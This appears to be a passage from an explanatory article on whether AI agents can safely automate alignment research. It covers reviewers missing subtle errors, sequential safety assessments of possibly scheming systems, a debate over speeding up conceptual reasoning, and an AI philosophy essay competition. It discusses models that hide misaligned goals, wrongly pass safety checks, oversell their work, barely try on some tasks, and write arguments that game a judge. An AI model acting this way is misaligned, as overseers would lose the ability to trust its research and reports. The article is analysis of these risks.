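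AI research could have more of these overlaps because copies of one model share the same training and many of the same habits. Agents can also produce many papers, which makes the overlaps harder to trace. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would have less to check if an agent picked out the most important papers, but they would then have to trust the agent's choices.

### Why careful reviewers might not notice

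Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot, because training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice.

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. The table compares two invented sets of papers, one by humans and one by an agent that has learned to avoid obvious errors.

| | Human papers | Agent's papers |
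|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 20 | 2 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 22 | about 6 |
| Errors that remain | 18 | about 16 |

After review, the two sets of papers contain almost the same number of errors, but the reviewer catches far fewer in the agent's papers and might easily conclude that they are much more reliable. If the agent writes ten times as many papers, many more errors will remain in total, and the reviewer will have less time for each paper.

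Scientists usually correct their mistakes eventually. In the 19th century, many physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers can't count on eventual correction, because developers might release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

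The plan also requires a series of correct assessments. If each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming system, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten rounds would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). After one mistake, a scheming system might help assess its successor.

Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of this is, but their argument does show that finding no sign of scheming isn't enough to justify relying on an agent's safety research. That doesn't mean people would do better without AI help, since agents could also find errors that people miss.

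### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic. (Alignment research is about making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.) He thinks developers should start by automating research they can check with experiments or formal methods. They could then do a huge amount of it and use the results to help automate conceptual work, which is harder to check. He thinks there is "a real shot" at doing this safely.

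But experiments involve judgement too. An agent searching for bad behaviour in another system has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up each situation and how to interpret the responses. Bowkis and colleagues warn that these small choices affect larger conclusions. Carlsmith's plan therefore depends partly on whether people can check enough of the choices before handing over more work.

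Developers could also train agents on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, they might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a better test. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model will have learned to predict the results of flawed tests. Developers would also need a way to tell whether the new test was better.

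Another approach is to break a difficult judgement into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help if the smaller judgements are easier, but someone still has to combine the answers. Debate between AI models has helped some judges check computer programs, where one counterexample can settle whether a program is correct. But a safety assessment may have to combine dozens of uncertain results that rest on the same assumptions, and existing debate methods aren't designed for that.

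Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking an agent to condense a large body of research into a few new, informative studies. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. If it succeeded, people could check the smaller set more carefully, but the new studies could still repeat an error that ran through all the original papers.

Researchers can test some of these ideas now. For example, they could secretly add errors to a collection of papers and count how many a team of people and AI reviewers finds. They could also give agents the notes from a completed project that is too recent to be in their training data, then compare the agents' decisions with what the original researchers later discovered. Either test would give better evidence than asking reviewers whether the agents' work looked convincing.

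### Hard to check, or not good enough yet?

A task can seem impossible to check only because current attempts are so poor. Suppose a plan for studying free buses is usable only if it meets ten requirements, such as including a comparison city and counting people who used to walk. Successive models meet three, five, seven and nine of them. A researcher who asks only whether each plan is usable will see four failures. If the next model meets all ten, the ability will seem to have appeared suddenly, although the models improved steadily.

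The same thing can happen in training. If no plan meets any of the requirements, the model can't learn from the checklist which attempts are better. Once some plans meet four requirements and others meet six, it can. Some people said the task was too vague to train on, but the problem may have been that the early plans were poor.

Scores on Cooper and colleagues' Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen since late 2024, which is some evidence of steady progress on arguments too. But that index uses expert ratings and other existing answers, and the bus checklist works because someone already knows what a good study needs. Perhaps nobody knows all the requirements for showing that a new kind of AI system is safe, so a model could meet every requirement on a checklist and still miss an essential one that isn't listed.

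Greenblatt expects progress to be uneven. In April 2026, he gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would become much less serious within a year on tasks like his, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely that similar problems would remain on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work isn't much easier than doing it. Developers have stronger commercial reasons to fix mistakes that customers notice than mistakes that even experts struggle to see.

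### Should developers improve conceptual reasoning first?

Some researchers want AI models' conceptual reasoning to improve faster than their other abilities. Redwood Research argues for this in *A basic case for accelerating conceptual reasoning capabilities* (2026), on the grounds that alignment and other important work especially need this ability. MATS's research fellowship description, *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, lists AI safety strategy and decision theory among the neglected areas where better reasoning would help.

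Greenblatt's experience gives this some support. He thinks models' tendency to oversell their work currently harms safety research only a little more than other AI research. But he expects the gap to grow as companies fix the problems that matter most to their customers. He also says that models barely seem to try on some conceptual and writing tasks, and that this holds back safety research in particular.

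williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, argues that the plan would be dangerous. In williawa's view, current AI systems already have somewhat misaligned goals, and weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming. A system that reasoned better about its own goals might realise that it could achieve more by hiding them. If that happened sooner, people would also have less time to use AI safely on narrower research tasks.

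Redwood Research had called this risk "a much more important downside" than the chance of speeding up AI progress overall, but still expected better reasoning to help safety research more than it helped scheming. Neither side has an experiment that settles the question, and the answer could depend on the system's goals. Better reasoning would probably make a system with good goals more useful and one with bad goals more dangerous, and developers can't yet reliably tell which they have.

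A different objection, from the LessWrong post *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, is that many weaknesses that hold back alignment research also hold back research on making AI more powerful. A model that reasons better when there is no answer to check could therefore help with both. The post concedes that alignment may need more philosophical breakthroughs than capabilities research does, so some philosophical skills could still help alignment more.

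The judge in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* only rates arguments with a number and takes no actions. But the researchers hope their method will lead to new reward models, which developers could use to train research agents. Those agents might become better at reasoning, or might only learn to write arguments that the judge rates too highly. So training such a judge might not be safer than training an agent to reason better.

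### Letting philosophers judge

In the first AI Philosophy Competition, philosophers judge AI-written essays. Each entrant could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to do most of the writing, though the rules allowed some human guidance, and entrants had to explain how they produced each essay. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne. The organisers, Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

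The top three essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and there is another $5,000 for creative methods. The methods may be more informative than the ranking. If the best entrants generated hundreds of drafts and had an AI judge choose among them, that would be some evidence that AI judges can select good philosophy. If they supplied the main ideas themselves, we would learn more about AI models as writing assistants. One reader who replied to the announcement predicted that the winning methods would mostly work around faults that AI companies will probably fix anyway, but hoped they would instead produce lasting improvements in philosophical ability.

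A winning essay won't necessarily be good by the standards of published philosophy, since it only has to beat other AI-written essays. The philosophers judging the essays will also know that AI models did most of the writing. When Haverals and Martin labelled passages as human or AI-written, people were more likely to choose the ones labelled human. That bias might make the philosophers too harsh overall, but it should affect their ranking less, because every essay carries the same label.

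The organisers could also have several AI judges rank the essays before the philosophers' results come out, so the models couldn't have seen the results in training. Most of the weakest entries might be easy to reject, so the more useful comparison would be among the essays that the philosophers found hard to rank, especially if they recorded which ones taught them something.
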